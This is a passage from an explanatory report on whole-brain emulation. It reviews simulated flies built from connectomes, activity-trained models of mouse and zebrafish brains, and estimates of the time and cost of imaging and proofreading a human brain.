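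A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon's fly uses only a few of them. Two control steering, one sets the forward speed, and others start grooming. The controllers then work out how to move the legs. Eon Systems compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to study how a fly chooses between simple actions, but an emulation would also have to simulate how the fly's body turns those signals into movement.

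Eon acknowledges that its simulated fly largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning, and doesn't prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Andregg added in his announcement that the simulated fly can't form long-term memories. He explained that Eon couldn't trace the actual motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body of the FlyWire fly. Eon plans to scan a brain and body together.

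Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the simulated body could hide mistakes in the simulated brain. Controllers that can already produce walking can turn almost any signal into convincing steps, even the output of a random number generator. The virtual world may also have been so simple that the fly had only one possible action at each moment. The glowing neurons shown beside the fly came from the vision model, which barely affected the fly's behaviour.

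Carboncopies wants modellers to compare activity inside the model with activity in real flies. One candidate for this comparison is the fly's compass, a ring of neurons whose activity shifts as the animal turns. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, another critique, also asked whether Eon's model had a working compass. The test is fair because Shiu and colleagues mention that a similar model has already reproduced the compass's activity.

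To illustrate the problem, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington built a "digital sphinx", a virtual fly controlled by a model of a worm's brain. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm model's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. One peer reviewer of the resulting paper, *The digital sphinx*, thought its main purpose was to refute Eon's claims. Srinivas Turaga, who co-wrote the vision model that Eon used, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might make it walk. He said Eon had published too little to show that its own model was any better.

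The comparison with Eon's fly isn't exact, because Brunton's team trained the connection between brain and body, whereas Eon says it chose its links by hand. Hand-chosen links have less scope to make up for a bad brain model. Eon could test whether its fly's behaviour depends on the wiring by putting a scrambled connectome into the same body. Shiu and colleagues had already run the equivalent test for feeding. When they shuffled the weights, the motor neuron MN9 almost stopped firing. The virtual fly's decision to eat therefore probably depends on the wiring, but its ability to walk doesn't.

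Realistic movement doesn't require a connectome. Janelia Research Campus's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies under the control of an artificial neural network trained to copy real flies' movements.

When The Verge asked Eon about its claims, the company replied with a link to its technical post. Shahab Bakhtiari, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, told The Verge that the post provided more context but was "insufficient to fully validate the claims". He had expected a detailed report with code that other scientists could use. According to The Decoder, at the time of the announcement Eon had released code for the 2024 brain model but not for its new connection to the body. Philip Shiu, who works at Eon, told The Transmitter that he would rather call the fly a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

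### What users built on the male map

The release of the male map led to a burst of amateur projects. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes virtual flies that played Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber, and one that controlled a robot. Mineault looked for the code behind them and found that most did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly, for instance, had learned a single track, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Some projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and the controller could have performed the task without the connectome.

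*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents a more careful attempt. Its model includes all 166,700 neurons and uses the same settings as Shiu's. A webcam provides vision, and the motor neurons drive a small walking machine whose motion sensors feed the model's senses of balance and leg position.

But ordinary software detects motion in the webcam image and passes the result to the fly's motion-detecting neurons, bypassing the earlier stages of its visual system. The software also reduces the activity of the leg motor neurons to two speeds, one for each side of the machine. The project therefore can't show whether the wiring alone could detect motion or coordinate six legs.

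The model does show that simulating a fly takes little computing power. A home computer with a mid-range graphics card takes about 14 milliseconds to simulate 20 milliseconds of activity, which is faster than a real fly's nervous system runs. This supports the finding by Zanichelli and colleagues that data, rather than hardware, limits the emulation of small brains.

Including the nerve cord in models should eventually allow better tests, because a model can now send its signals through the fly's own motor neurons. Mineault considers it an unsolved research problem to get the full loop working in an intact connectome.

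### The worm as counter-evidence

The 1986 map of the worm has still not led to an accepted emulation. Asterisk magazine traced the attempts in 2025. In 2004, a Hiroshima University team released a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head, but they had used machine learning to find settings that produced this reaction. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, has made little progress towards a realistic whole-brain model in the past ten years because it lacks data.

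David Dalrymple, who later proposed the ten-year uploading plan at the Oxford workshop, also worked on the worm. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned his project in 2012, and the problem is still open in 2026. His mistake is a reason to be cautious about more recent optimistic dates, since he knew the subject well and was forecasting progress on the simplest brain available.

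Poor instruments were one reason for the delay. For decades, researchers measured a neuron's electrical properties by attaching an electrode to it by hand, and could manage about three neurons at a time. According to Asterisk, newer microscopes and glowing proteins have made the task possible, although researchers would need to collect data from thousands of worms.

But Shiu and colleagues cite research in which the worm's connectome did not predict well how activity spreads through its nervous system. They take this as evidence that signals outside the synapses are important, as Barry Bentley had argued at the Oxford workshop.

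The fly model may have done better partly because its tests were easier. The worm research looked at how activity spreads throughout a nervous system, while the fly tests followed two well-studied reflexes from the senses to the muscles. If researchers activated neurons all over a real fly's brain and measured every response, the model might score well below 91%.

Edward Boyden, whose MIT laboratory invented expansion microscopy, and others propose doing this thoroughly in the worm. In The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, they suggest stimulating each neuron with light while recording all the others, to show directly how it affects them. They would then preserve the same worms and map their wiring and molecules. Modellers could use these aligned datasets to learn how molecules determine a neuron's behaviour. They could check the model by removing an ion channel (a pore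 that lets electrical charge into or out of a cell) from both the model and a living worm and comparing the results.

This work has to start with a small animal, because researchers can't divide a living brain into pieces and test them in parallel. Suppose each test takes one second:

| Animal | Every neuron once | Every pair of neurons once |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 5 minutes | 13 hours |
| Fly | 39 hours | about 300 years |
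| Mouse | 2.2 years | tens of millions of years |

Testing a mouse's neurons one by one would take about as long as the mouse lives. Stimulating many neurons at once would save time, and a connectome could help researchers choose which tests to run. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, a mathematical analysis of the fly's wiring, suggests that the fly brain's activity is best described by small groups of neurons that have little effect on one another. If experiments confirm this, researchers could test each group separately and skip most pairs of neurons. Such groups would also help explain why Shiu's simple model could predict two reflexes without getting the rest of the brain right.

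### Missing learning, and what the fly means for the dates

Shiu's model has equations for each neuron's voltage and input, but its connection weights never change, so it can't learn. Neither can Eon's fly. Real flies, however, form complex memories. Asterisk points out that learning alters properties of the neurons, such as their firing threshold, as well as the connections, so a fly model that formed such memories would need rules for changing both.

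Leaving learning out of a model matters less for a fly than it would for a mouse. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines how they work, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. Feeding and grooming are also mostly innate. The fly models have therefore tested the idea that wiring is enough in a case where it is most likely to be true.

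The fly results are a good reason to expect more from connectomes. Wiring, predicted signs and a crude neuron model correctly predicted several things that nobody knew. Before 2024, it was reasonable to doubt that they would predict anything useful about a whole brain. The results make Schons's estimate of three to eight years for a small animal more believable, though *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that much of the fly neuroscience community had thought uploading a fly was probably decades away.

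Even so, Shiu's model falls short of the minimum standard for an emulation that he and his co-authors later set in the *State of Brain Emulation Report*. The standard requires a model to distinguish between types of cell, but Shiu's treats all neurons alike except for whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Lappalainen's method can fill in some of the differences, but so far only for one part of the visual system.

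The same results should barely change estimates of when a mouse brain will be emulated, and they don't support Eon's plan to do it by 2028. If maps are this informative, a mouse connectome would be a better investment, but modellers would still need to know which connections are excitatory and which are inhibitory, the properties of many more cell types and the rules of learning. The fly models are even weaker evidence about a human emulation that keeps a person's memories. The neuroscientists in the 2024 survey were divided over whether a preserved brain's structure would be enough to recover memories, and nobody has tried to recover one with a fly model.

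A better reason to move the mouse date earlier would be a fly model that learned to avoid a smell paired with a bitter taste about as quickly as real flies do, using learning rules its makers had measured in other flies.

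## How well activity-trained models predict real brains

Researchers have tested activity-trained models on held-out recordings most thoroughly in mice and larval zebrafish. The models are good at predicting how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to new videos. They are worse at forecasting activity across a whole brain, and few researchers have checked whether they can predict what happens when someone interferes with a brain.

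### Mice watching videos

The best-known model is the digital twin of the mouse visual cortex from Andreas Tolias's laboratory. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. They trained the model's shared core on eight of the mice, using about 66,000 neurons and more than 15 hours of video. They then froze the core and fitted only the rest of the model to four new mice.

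They scored the model by the correlation between its predictions and the recordings, divided by the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach despite the noise:

score = correlation / highest possible correlation

On new videos, the models with the shared core passed a median score of 0.65 in all four mice with less than 30 minutes of recording from each. Models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour of recording to do the same. Squaring the score gives roughly the share of predictable variation a model captures, so 0.65 means about 42%. For the mouse that the MICrONS project later mapped, the shared core raised the median scores from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76, and the higher scores mean the models captured about 34–58% of the predictable variation.

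The team trained the model only on natural videos but also tested it on still photographs and artificial patterns such as flashing dots. On small patches of drifting stripes, its score passed 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of recordings from the new mouse watching ordinary video. Without the shared core, reaching that score took more than an hour of recordings.

The model also reproduced the classic finding that many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Wang and colleagues measured this angle in about 30,000 real neurons and their digital counterparts. Among the 11% of neurons most selective for angle, the two measurements typically differed by 4 degrees.

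More surprisingly, the model contained information about anatomy, although it was not trained on any. It describes each neuron's responses with 512 weights. Using these weights alone, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas a neuron was in 68% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It identified the neuron's type, out of 11, 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. Depth could explain some of the accuracy on type, because deeper neurons give noisier images and different types lie at different depths. But the weights still improved accuracy when the classifier was also given the depth. So a neuron's activity reveals something about its structure, though 32% accuracy is far too low for this method to replace a map.

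Wang and colleagues point out that their model covers only parts of the visual system in mice passively watching a screen. It includes only excitatory neurons, and it takes the animal's running and eye movements as inputs, whereas an emulation would have to generate them.

### More data helps more than a bigger network

In April 2026, *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues) introduced a larger model based on recordings of 2.3 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice, with more than 150 billion measurements in total. The recordings came from 323 sessions, which covered an average of only about 7,000 neurons each.

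OmniMouse can predict how a mouse's neurons will respond to a video, forecast their activity from the recent past, or infer the mouse's running speed and pupil measurements from that activity. It beat specialised models on nearly all of these tasks. Its accuracy kept rising as the team added data, but making the network bigger soon stopped helping. By contrast, large language models kept improving as they got bigger because they had so much text to learn from.

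This agrees with the finding by Zanichelli and colleagues that emulation is short of data. It is also good news for teams planning to collect a lot of data, such as Stanford's, although Stanford's scanners can't record single neurons. Willeke and colleagues have so far shown only steady improvement, in one part of the brain, but they suggest that larger and richer datasets might produce sudden new abilities, as happened with language models. That is possible, but they also cite researchers who doubt that the scaling laws of machine learning apply to recordings of single neurons, partly because animals and recording sessions differ so much.

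### Forecasting a whole fish brain

A larval zebrafish is small and transparent, so a microscope can record most of its brain at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turned one such recording into a public benchmark for forecasting brain activity. The recording covers 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old fish, measured every 0.9 seconds for about two hours. The team held the fish by the head, projected moving patterns beneath it and detected its attempts to swim from nerve signals in its tail. The experiment had nine parts, each designed to test a different behaviour.

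A forecasting model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and must predict the next 30 seconds for every neuron. Its score at each step ahead is the mean absolute error, the average gap between prediction and reality:

error at step h = average over all neurons and test moments of |predicted activity − recorded activity|

Lueckmann and colleagues compared five kinds of model with two simple baselines. One predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. The other uses the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the same pattern.

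The models generally beat both, but less reliably when they had only four seconds of activity to work from. The best model under that limit analysed the whole three-dimensional video of the brain, and its lead over the others was largest for the very next measurement. At 30 seconds ahead, only 53 of 120 test runs, across all the models, beat the average response to the pattern, so knowing what the fish was looking at was often more useful than a trained model of its brain. With four minutes of activity, the models did better at long range and no longer had this problem.

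However, with the longer input, a model that predicted each neuron only from its own past did about as well as models that could also use the other neurons. This is important for emulation because a brain works through the effects neurons have on each other, and a model can apparently get a competitive score on ZAPBench while ignoring those effects.

In one part of the experiment, each side of the fish's view turned light or dark, and the team kept this part out of the training data. On this part, the video model had an advantage only in predicting the next measurement. One of the other models did badly because it relied on information about the patterns the fish saw, and it had never been trained on this one.

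The best forecasts are hard to judge in absolute terms because brain activity is partly random and nobody knows what error a perfect model would make. The recording is also slow. A zebrafish neuron can fire about a hundred times between one measurement and the next, so even a perfect score would show only that a model had captured the slower changes in activity.

A later model was run on its own predictions, which is closer to emulation. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports that the model's activity didn't die out or run out of control. Its average error for the next step was under 0.02, on a scale where 0 means a neuron certainly won't fire and 1 means it certainly will. However, if most neurons are silent most of the time, a model that always predicted near-silence would also have a small error. These results can't be compared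 with ZAPBench's because the recordings and the scale are different.

### Whether the fish's wiring improves the forecasts

The team also scanned the ZAPBench fish's brain with an electron microscope, and a draft map of its wiring now exists. According to the project's web page, Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, the map covers about 140,000 neurons, and researchers can look up both the activity and the connections of the same cell. Proofreaders are spending about 35 person-years on the map, or roughly half an hour per neuron, about the same as for a fly neuron.

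The combined data should settle whether a wiring map improves forecasts, but they haven't yet. Laboratories can request the unfinished map only if they agree not to submit papers or preprints using it until 1 December 2027. *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain* (Chen, 2026) describes using the combined data to test ideas about particular circuits, such as the one that steadies the fish's eyes as it moves, but gives no forecasting results.

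*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a ZAPBench model that learns a correction for the whole brain from the recordings, as a substitute for the missing connectome. If models that use the real connectome predict activity better than models with a substitute like this, that will be good evidence that the connectome contains information the recordings don't. If they don't, the recordings may already contain most of what matters at one measurement per second, or modellers may not yet know how to use the connectome.

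### The recording gap

Schons's requirement is 200 measurements a second from every neuron. The table applies this requirement to three animals and compares the results with the best recordings so far.

| | Neurons | Measurements per neuron per second | Total per second | Multiple of today's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the 1980s | 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 1/20,000 |
| ZAPBench fish | 71,721 | about 1 | 78,000 | 1/255 |
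| Best optical recording in a mouse | 1 million | 20 | 20 million | 1 |
| Needed for a larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 200 | 20 million | 1 |
| Needed for a mouse | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion | 700 |
| Needed for a human | 86 billion | 200 | 17.2 trillion | 860,000 |

A complete recording of a larval zebrafish would therefore need no more measurements per second than the best mouse recordings already achieve. The difficulty is taking them fast enough, but recording speed is improving. In *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used proteins that respond to a neuron's voltage, which changes much faster than the calcium signal in ZAPBench.

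The 700-fold gap for a mouse is a factor of 70 in the number of neurons and a factor of 10 in speed. At past rates of progress, it would close between 2050 and the mid-2060s. The gap for a human brain would not close until the early 2080s, even at the roughly twelvefold growth per decade that the table implies. That rate is generous, because it comes from comparing old electrodes with the best modern microscope.

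The trend may also stop, because most of the missing neurons are in places that instruments can't reach without doing harm. Brain tissue scatters light, so a microscope needs a stronger laser to see deeper. Wang and colleagues, who built the model of the mouse visual cortex, increased their laser's power with depth according to this formula:

P = P₀ × e^(z/220)

Here P₀ is the power at the surface and z is the depth in micrometres. The power doubles about every 0.15 millimetres of depth. They used up to 100 milliwatts at a depth of about 0.42 millimetres. The same formula gives 1.4 watts at one millimetre and about 12 kilowatts at three, so the heat would destroy the brain tissue long before the deepest neurons could be imaged. Other kinds of laser can image somewhat deeper, but their light still fades exponentially with depth.

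Although the fish were transparent, the light was toxic to them, so Lueckmann and colleagues had to limit their experiment to about two hours. They still missed some cells on the underside of the brain.

Electrodes can go deeper, but each one damages the tissue it passes through. A typical device records up to about 1,000 neurons, so recording every neuron in a mouse's brain would take 70,000 devices. If the brain were a cube, the devices would have to be inserted about 0.03 millimetres apart, leaving little tissue between them. Schons adds that it can be hard to tell which neuron produced which signal.

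More money would buy more microscopes and electrodes, but not a safe way to reach every neuron. A lower standard of 20 measurements a second would shrink the gap for mice from 700-fold to 70-fold, but researchers would still have to record from 70 times as many neurons. Schons expects recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain infeasible in the near term. For now, a mouse brain model trained on activity has to estimate the activity of most neurons without recordings of them.

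### Good predictions for the wrong reasons

A model that has learned which neurons are active together, but not which ones drive which, should fail to predict how a brain responds when somebody switches neurons on or off.

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, set up a case in which ordinary recordings are misleading. They simulated two circuits, each with 500 neurons divided between two areas, A and B. Signals travelled only from A to B in one circuit and in both directions in the other. The team adjusted the circuits until their normal activity was almost identical.

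They then trained two kinds of network to imitate each circuit. One was a standard network in which any neuron could excite or inhibit any other. The other followed some rules from biology, such as that each neuron could only excite or only inhibit, and that inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area. Finally, they switched area B on or off and compared what happened in area A. The table shows how far each network's activity was from that of the circuit it imitated, so lower is better.

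| | Normal activity | Area B switched on or off |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.16–0.17 | 1.15–1.22 |
| Network with biological rules | 0.18–0.19 | 0.25–0.28 |

The standard network predicted normal activity slightly better than the network with biological rules, but it predicted the effect of the interference far worse. Its prediction of the change in how often area A became active was off by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the other network. Sourmpis and colleagues found the same pattern with recordings from living mice.

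This is a serious problem for the shortcut, because most of its tests measure normal activity. A team that chose the model with the best score on held-out recordings would have chosen the wrong one here. But the remedy was fairly easy, since the two rules about excitation and inhibition helped most and neither requires a complete connectome.

*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a model to predict how small electric currents in the visual system would change two monkeys' choices in a visual task. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.53, so the predictions accounted for about 28% of the variation. That is clearly better than chance and useful for designing experiments, but an emulation would need to predict much more accurately. The current affects all the tissue near the electrode, so the study did not test predictions about individual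 neurons.

### New situations, missing regions and learning

The visual cortex model predicts responses to unfamiliar pictures well, and other researchers have confirmed this kind of result with a demanding test. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* trained a model on mice's responses to 5,100 photographs, used it to design new images for particular neurons, and then tested those images on the same neurons.

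Many studies now rely on models instead of living animals. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, for example, used digital twins to screen more than a million images per neuron, which would be impossible in a living mouse. The paper names its reliance on these models as its main limitation. It also analysed only neurons whose activity the model predicted well. This is sensible when studying vision, but an emulation would also have to include the neurons that the model predicts badly.

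All of these tests changed what the animal saw, but none put it in a new kind of situation, such as exploring freely, going hungry or meeting another mouse. ZAPBench covers a wider range of behaviour, but its only stimuli were visual. Lueckmann and colleagues also expect models trained on its one fish to predict other fish less accurately.

Unrecorded regions are a problem even in the zebrafish, where the recording includes about half as many neurons as the draft map. If a neuron outside the recording drives two neurons inside it, a model may wrongly learn that one of the two drives the other. In the mouse, almost the whole brain is outside the recording, and the model gets only indirect information about how those regions affect the visual cortex, from measurements such as pupil width.

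There is even less evidence that the models can predict learning. The recordings are too short to show how a brain changes over days. The fish was recorded for two hours, and the sessions used to fit the mouse model to new animals lasted about an hour each. The fish did adjust its effort within a 30-second period when the team changed how far the scene moved with each swimming stroke. The errors on ZAPBench also tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably plays a role in learning and memory.

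A better test would be to record the same neurons for several weeks while a mouse learned a task, train a model on the first few days, and see whether it could predict the later recordings. Until a model passes a test like this, there is little reason to expect that the low-fidelity mouse emulation the Berkeley group thought possible in four years would learn as a mouse does.

### Filling the gaps with wiring and other animals

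Supporters of activity-trained models can reply that nobody needs to record every neuron in one animal. Mouse brains have enough in common that the shared core, trained on data from eight mice, improves predictions for a ninth. Researchers could therefore record different regions in different mice and combine the results, which would suit a generic emulation much better than a personal one.

*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons with similar responses to videos are more likely to be connected, even when they are in different visual areas. Wang and colleagues report that their model's description of a neuron's responses helps to predict its connections, even after accounting for how close the cells are. If activity carries information about wiring, a wiring map should carry information about the activity of neurons that nobody has recorded.

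This is a good argument for combining the two approaches but a weaker one for skipping the map, because a tendency for similar neurons to connect doesn't show which synapses exist. The aligned data from MICrONS also comes from a region whose input researchers can easily control by changing the video. Deeper regions get their input from other parts of the brain, so it would be harder to work out what their neurons respond to.

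### An experiment that could decide it

The most informative experiment would test how well models predict a brain's response when researchers stimulate chosen neurons. Researchers would record activity in an animal's brain, then use light to switch on small groups of neurons, including many combinations left out of the training data. Each model would have to predict how all the other neurons responded. Zanichelli and colleagues want the standard tests for emulations to include responses to controlled interference.

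Researchers should compare at least three models: one trained only on normal activity, one also given the animal's wiring, and a simple baseline that predicts the strongest responses in nearby neurons. Sourmpis and colleagues have shown, in a simulated mouse, that a good model can be used to identify the few neurons with the strongest effect on the animal's movement. Researchers could use the same method to find the stimulations for which the three models' predictions differ most, and test those first.

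A larval zebrafish would be the best place to start, because its brain is small and transparent. The ZAPBench fish can't be used because its brain is now in slices, so researchers would have to stimulate and record a new fish before mapping its brain.

If the model trained only on activity did as well as the one with the wiring, it would make sense to shift spending from connectomes to recording. If only the model with the wiring did well, activity-trained models could still be useful to doctors and vision researchers, but a mouse emulation would have to wait for a mouse connectome. If both failed, the missing information would probably be in the chemistry of the synapses or in signals that don't pass through them, and even Schons's dates for small animals would seem too early.

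## What changes between a mouse and a human brain

A mouse emulation would show that the methods work on a mammal, but its date and cost couldn't be scaled up to a human brain by a single factor, because each part of the work grows differently. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's and about 2,400 times the volume. Imaging time grows with the volume. The amount of proofreading depends on the number of neurons and the length of their fibres, and the amount of computing depends mostly on the number of synapses. The work of finding out how neurons learn depends little on brain size.

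Neuron density also varies widely within the brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, about 69 billion of the 86 billion human neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The cerebellum takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, so its neurons are packed more than 30 times as densely as those elsewhere. Leaving it out would reduce the number of neurons to trace by about four-fifths, but the amount of imaging by only a tenth.

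The number of synapses may increase less than the number of neurons. Cortical neurons in macaque monkeys receive two to five times fewer synapses than their counterparts in mice. If the same is true of people, a human brain has less than 1,200 times as many synapses as a mouse brain.

### How long a human scan would take

A microscope-year is the work one microscope does in a year of continuous running. A forum post from 2026 estimates that 20 fast electron microscopes would need about four years for a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. Multiplying by 2,400 gives about 190,000 microscope-years for a human brain.

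Other estimates for electron microscopes are higher. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes working for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years. In a peer-reviewed comparison of imaging methods, Collins and colleagues calculate 333,333 microscope-years for the fastest design they considered. These figures are close enough to suggest that the order of magnitude is right.

Expansion microscopy could be much faster, but only with equipment that nobody has built. At the speed of LICONN, which stains nearly all the protein in expanded tissue, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. The forum post reduces this to 16,000 by assuming a microscope with LICONN's level of detail and the speed of ExA-SPIM, the Allen Institute's light-sheet microscope, which is 56 times as fast. Collins and colleagues left ExA-SPIM out of their comparison because its images would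 probably be too coarse for tracing neurons, even in tissue expanded 24-fold.

The fastest method that Collins and colleagues propose is VIPS, which researchers have used to image mouse olfactory bulbs. They photograph a layer of swollen tissue, dissolve it with ultraviolet light and then photograph the next layer. In the original experiment, the tissue had swollen to twice its width, which was enough to follow axons but not to reconstruct all the dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues assume that 4.5-fold swelling would be enough, and calculate that imaging a human brain would take 11,363 microscope-years.

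| Method | Mouse (microscope-years) | Human (microscope-years) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope used for a cubic millimetre of human cortex | 438 | 1,050,000 | Speed achieved |
| LICONN | about 370 | about 900,000 | Speed achieved on a tiny sample |
| Fastest electron microscope in Collins and colleagues | 140 | 333,000 | Speed projected |
| Electron microscopes in the 2026 forum post | 80 | 190,000 | Estimated for a mouse, then scaled up |
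| LICONN's detail at ExA-SPIM's speed | about 7 | 16,000 | Not built |
| VIPS with 4.5-fold swelling | 4.7 | 11,400 | Not tried for tracing every neuron |

The two lowest figures are similar because both are based on an assumed microscope speed of somewhat under a billion voxels a second. Neither method has produced a traceable map at that speed, so the figures don't confirm each other.

Repeated staining would add to the time. E11 Bio's barcodes needed twelve rounds of imaging. If every round took as long as the first, the total would rise from 16,000 microscope-years to 192,000, about the same as for electron microscopy. Imaging the barcodes at a lower resolution would avoid much of this increase.

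Size also causes new problems in handling the tissue. Collins and colleagues note that a human brain swollen 24-fold could be more than 3.5 metres long. Researchers would have to cut it up, but nobody has a method that reliably preserves the fibres along each cut, whether the cutting is done before or after swelling. For electron microscopy, slicing alone would take 200 automatic machines more than 11 years, compared with less than two days for a mouse brain.

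Collins and colleagues think a human connectome based on expansion microscopy might be feasible in 25 to 50 years, or between about 2050 and 2075, though they call this highly uncertain. They expect electron microscopy to take much longer. Schons hopes for a human emulation in the late 2040s, slightly before the earliest of these dates, even though an emulation would need the connectome first.

### X-rays as a way round the microscopes

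X-rays pass through centimetres of soft tissue, so researchers can image a thick block from many angles and reconstruct it in three dimensions without cutting it into thin slices. The strongest beams come from synchrotrons, which are ring-shaped particle accelerators. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of roughly ten synchrotron facilities in the Asia-Pacific region, aims to map an entire human brain this way. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre per minute. At that speed, imaging the 1.2 million cubic millimetres of a human brain would take about 2.3 years.

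However, SYNAPSE's voxels are 0.3 micrometres wide, small enough to show cells and long bundles of fibres but not synapses. The collaboration has no plans to map synapses. Other X-ray methods can resolve them, but so far only slowly and in samples less than a millimetre across.

Swelling the tissue before X-ray imaging might combine speed with detail. Collins (2026), in *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, calculates that 20-fold swelling would reduce the effective size of a 0.3-micrometre voxel to 15 nanometres. Tenfold swelling would reduce it to only 30 nanometres, which is coarser than the 18 nanometres that Collins and colleagues took as the limit for tracing with cube-shaped voxels.

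But 20-fold swelling in each dimension increases the volume 8,000-fold, so a human brain would fill nearly 10 cubic metres. Collins puts the upper limit of current systems at half a cubic millimetre per minute. At that rate, one beamline (a working station at a synchrotron) would need about 36,500 years to image it.

Larger detectors could cut this time sharply. Doubling a detector's width and height lets it image eight times the volume at once with only twice as many pictures, so the work goes four times as fast. With detectors ten times as wide and tall, and no loss of speed per picture, one beamline would need about 365 years and ten would need 37. This approach is promising enough to justify more research, but it would work only if the tissue can survive the beam.

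Collins's experiment tested an earlier step, whether expanded brain tissue can be made visible to X-rays. A contractor expanded a piece of mouse cortex 18-fold and stained it with gold, after which it shrank to about eight times its original width. An ordinary laboratory X-ray microscope then showed the cell bodies, which Collins believes is the first time anyone has seen biological features in expanded tissue with X-rays. Axons and dendrites were invisible, probably because gold had settled in the wrong places. The gold had also penetrated only the edges of the sample.

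A synchrotron's beam is so intense that it would destroy the gel unless researchers froze it and perhaps added protective chemicals. The gold stain absorbs X-rays strongly, which could heat the gel even more. Nobody has yet shown that frozen, gold-stained, expanded tissue can withstand the beam.

### A cubic millimetre of human cortex

The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to trace its wiring is about one cubic millimetre. Surgeons removed it from a patient's temporal cortex during an operation for epilepsy, and researchers at Harvard and Google published the map in 2024. Imaging took 326 days on a single electron microscope costing about $4 million, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in the sample.

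Experts then spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they proofread, and the original release included only 104 proofread neurons. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years. Paying proofreaders $10 an hour would cost $3 trillion.

This total is only a rough guide. Many of the tightly packed neurons in the cerebellum are smaller than those in the cortex and might take less time. But the edges of the block cut most long axons short, so the experts didn't have to follow them to their ends. If software made one error per 100,000 slices, its trace of a fibre running the 17-centimetre length of a human brain would contain more than 50 errors.

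Even if PATHFINDER's 84-fold saving applied to human tissue, proofreading would still take 1.8 million person-years and cost about $36 billion at $10 an hour. Keeping that cost to $1 billion would limit people to an average of four seconds per neuron. A human map therefore needs almost complete automation, although a mouse map could be affordable with some human help.

### Whether the map costs more than the emulation

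The forum post puts the cost of scanning a human brain at about $100 billion with electron microscopes and about $4 billion with the faster expansion method. Its author calculated these figures with help from an AI model, which also wrote most of the appendices detailing the costs. The figures help show what the cost depends on, but they are not expert estimates.

The $100 billion figure uses the low end of the post's price range for microscopes. If each microscope lasts four years, 190,000 microscope-years require about 48,000 microscopes. At $1 million each, plus an equal amount for maintenance, they would cost about $95 billion. At $10 million each, the post's highest price, the total would be nearly $1 trillion.

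The $4 billion would buy 16,000 microscopes at $250,000 each, enough to finish the imaging in a year. It would not cover most of the work of preparing the tissue, storing the images and tracing the neurons.

The figures from Collins and colleagues imply an even lower price for equipment. A project using VIPS would need about 1,140 microscopes to finish in ten years, at $300,000 each or $340 million in total. At 18-nanometre resolution, the raw images would fill 206 exabytes, and hard disks to store them would cost about $2.3 billion at 2023 prices. Storage would become a minor cost if the images compress as well as some electron microscope images have.

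Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, assuming that software does nearly all the proofreading. He also expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions, even though it would require a connectome.

The two estimates are compatible if mapping becomes cheaper. According to a footnote, the connectome estimate uses current prices for microscopes and storage, while the emulation would not be finished until the late 2040s. If the cost of mapping a neuron kept halving every five years, a $100 billion map would cost about $14 billion by 2040, which would fit within a budget of tens of billions.

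Some of the other costs would not grow with the size of the brain. Once software had learned to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, it could do so for any number of neurons. Researchers might therefore not need 1,200 times as much training data for a human brain as for a mouse brain, though they would have to check that the predictions hold in human tissue.

But the $100 billion figure is optimistic. Schons gets it by multiplying the price of a mouse map by 1,000, yet he puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. At $200–300 million, a human map would cost $200–300 billion. Imaging and storage grow with volume, so if they made up most of the cost, the multiplier should be closer to 2,400, for a total of $480–720 billion. After the same fall in prices, the map would cost about $70–100 billion in 2040, which is most or all of a budget of tens of billions.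 Schons allows for the emulation to cost ten times his estimate, which would be enough to cover the more expensive map.

### Simulating 86 billion neurons

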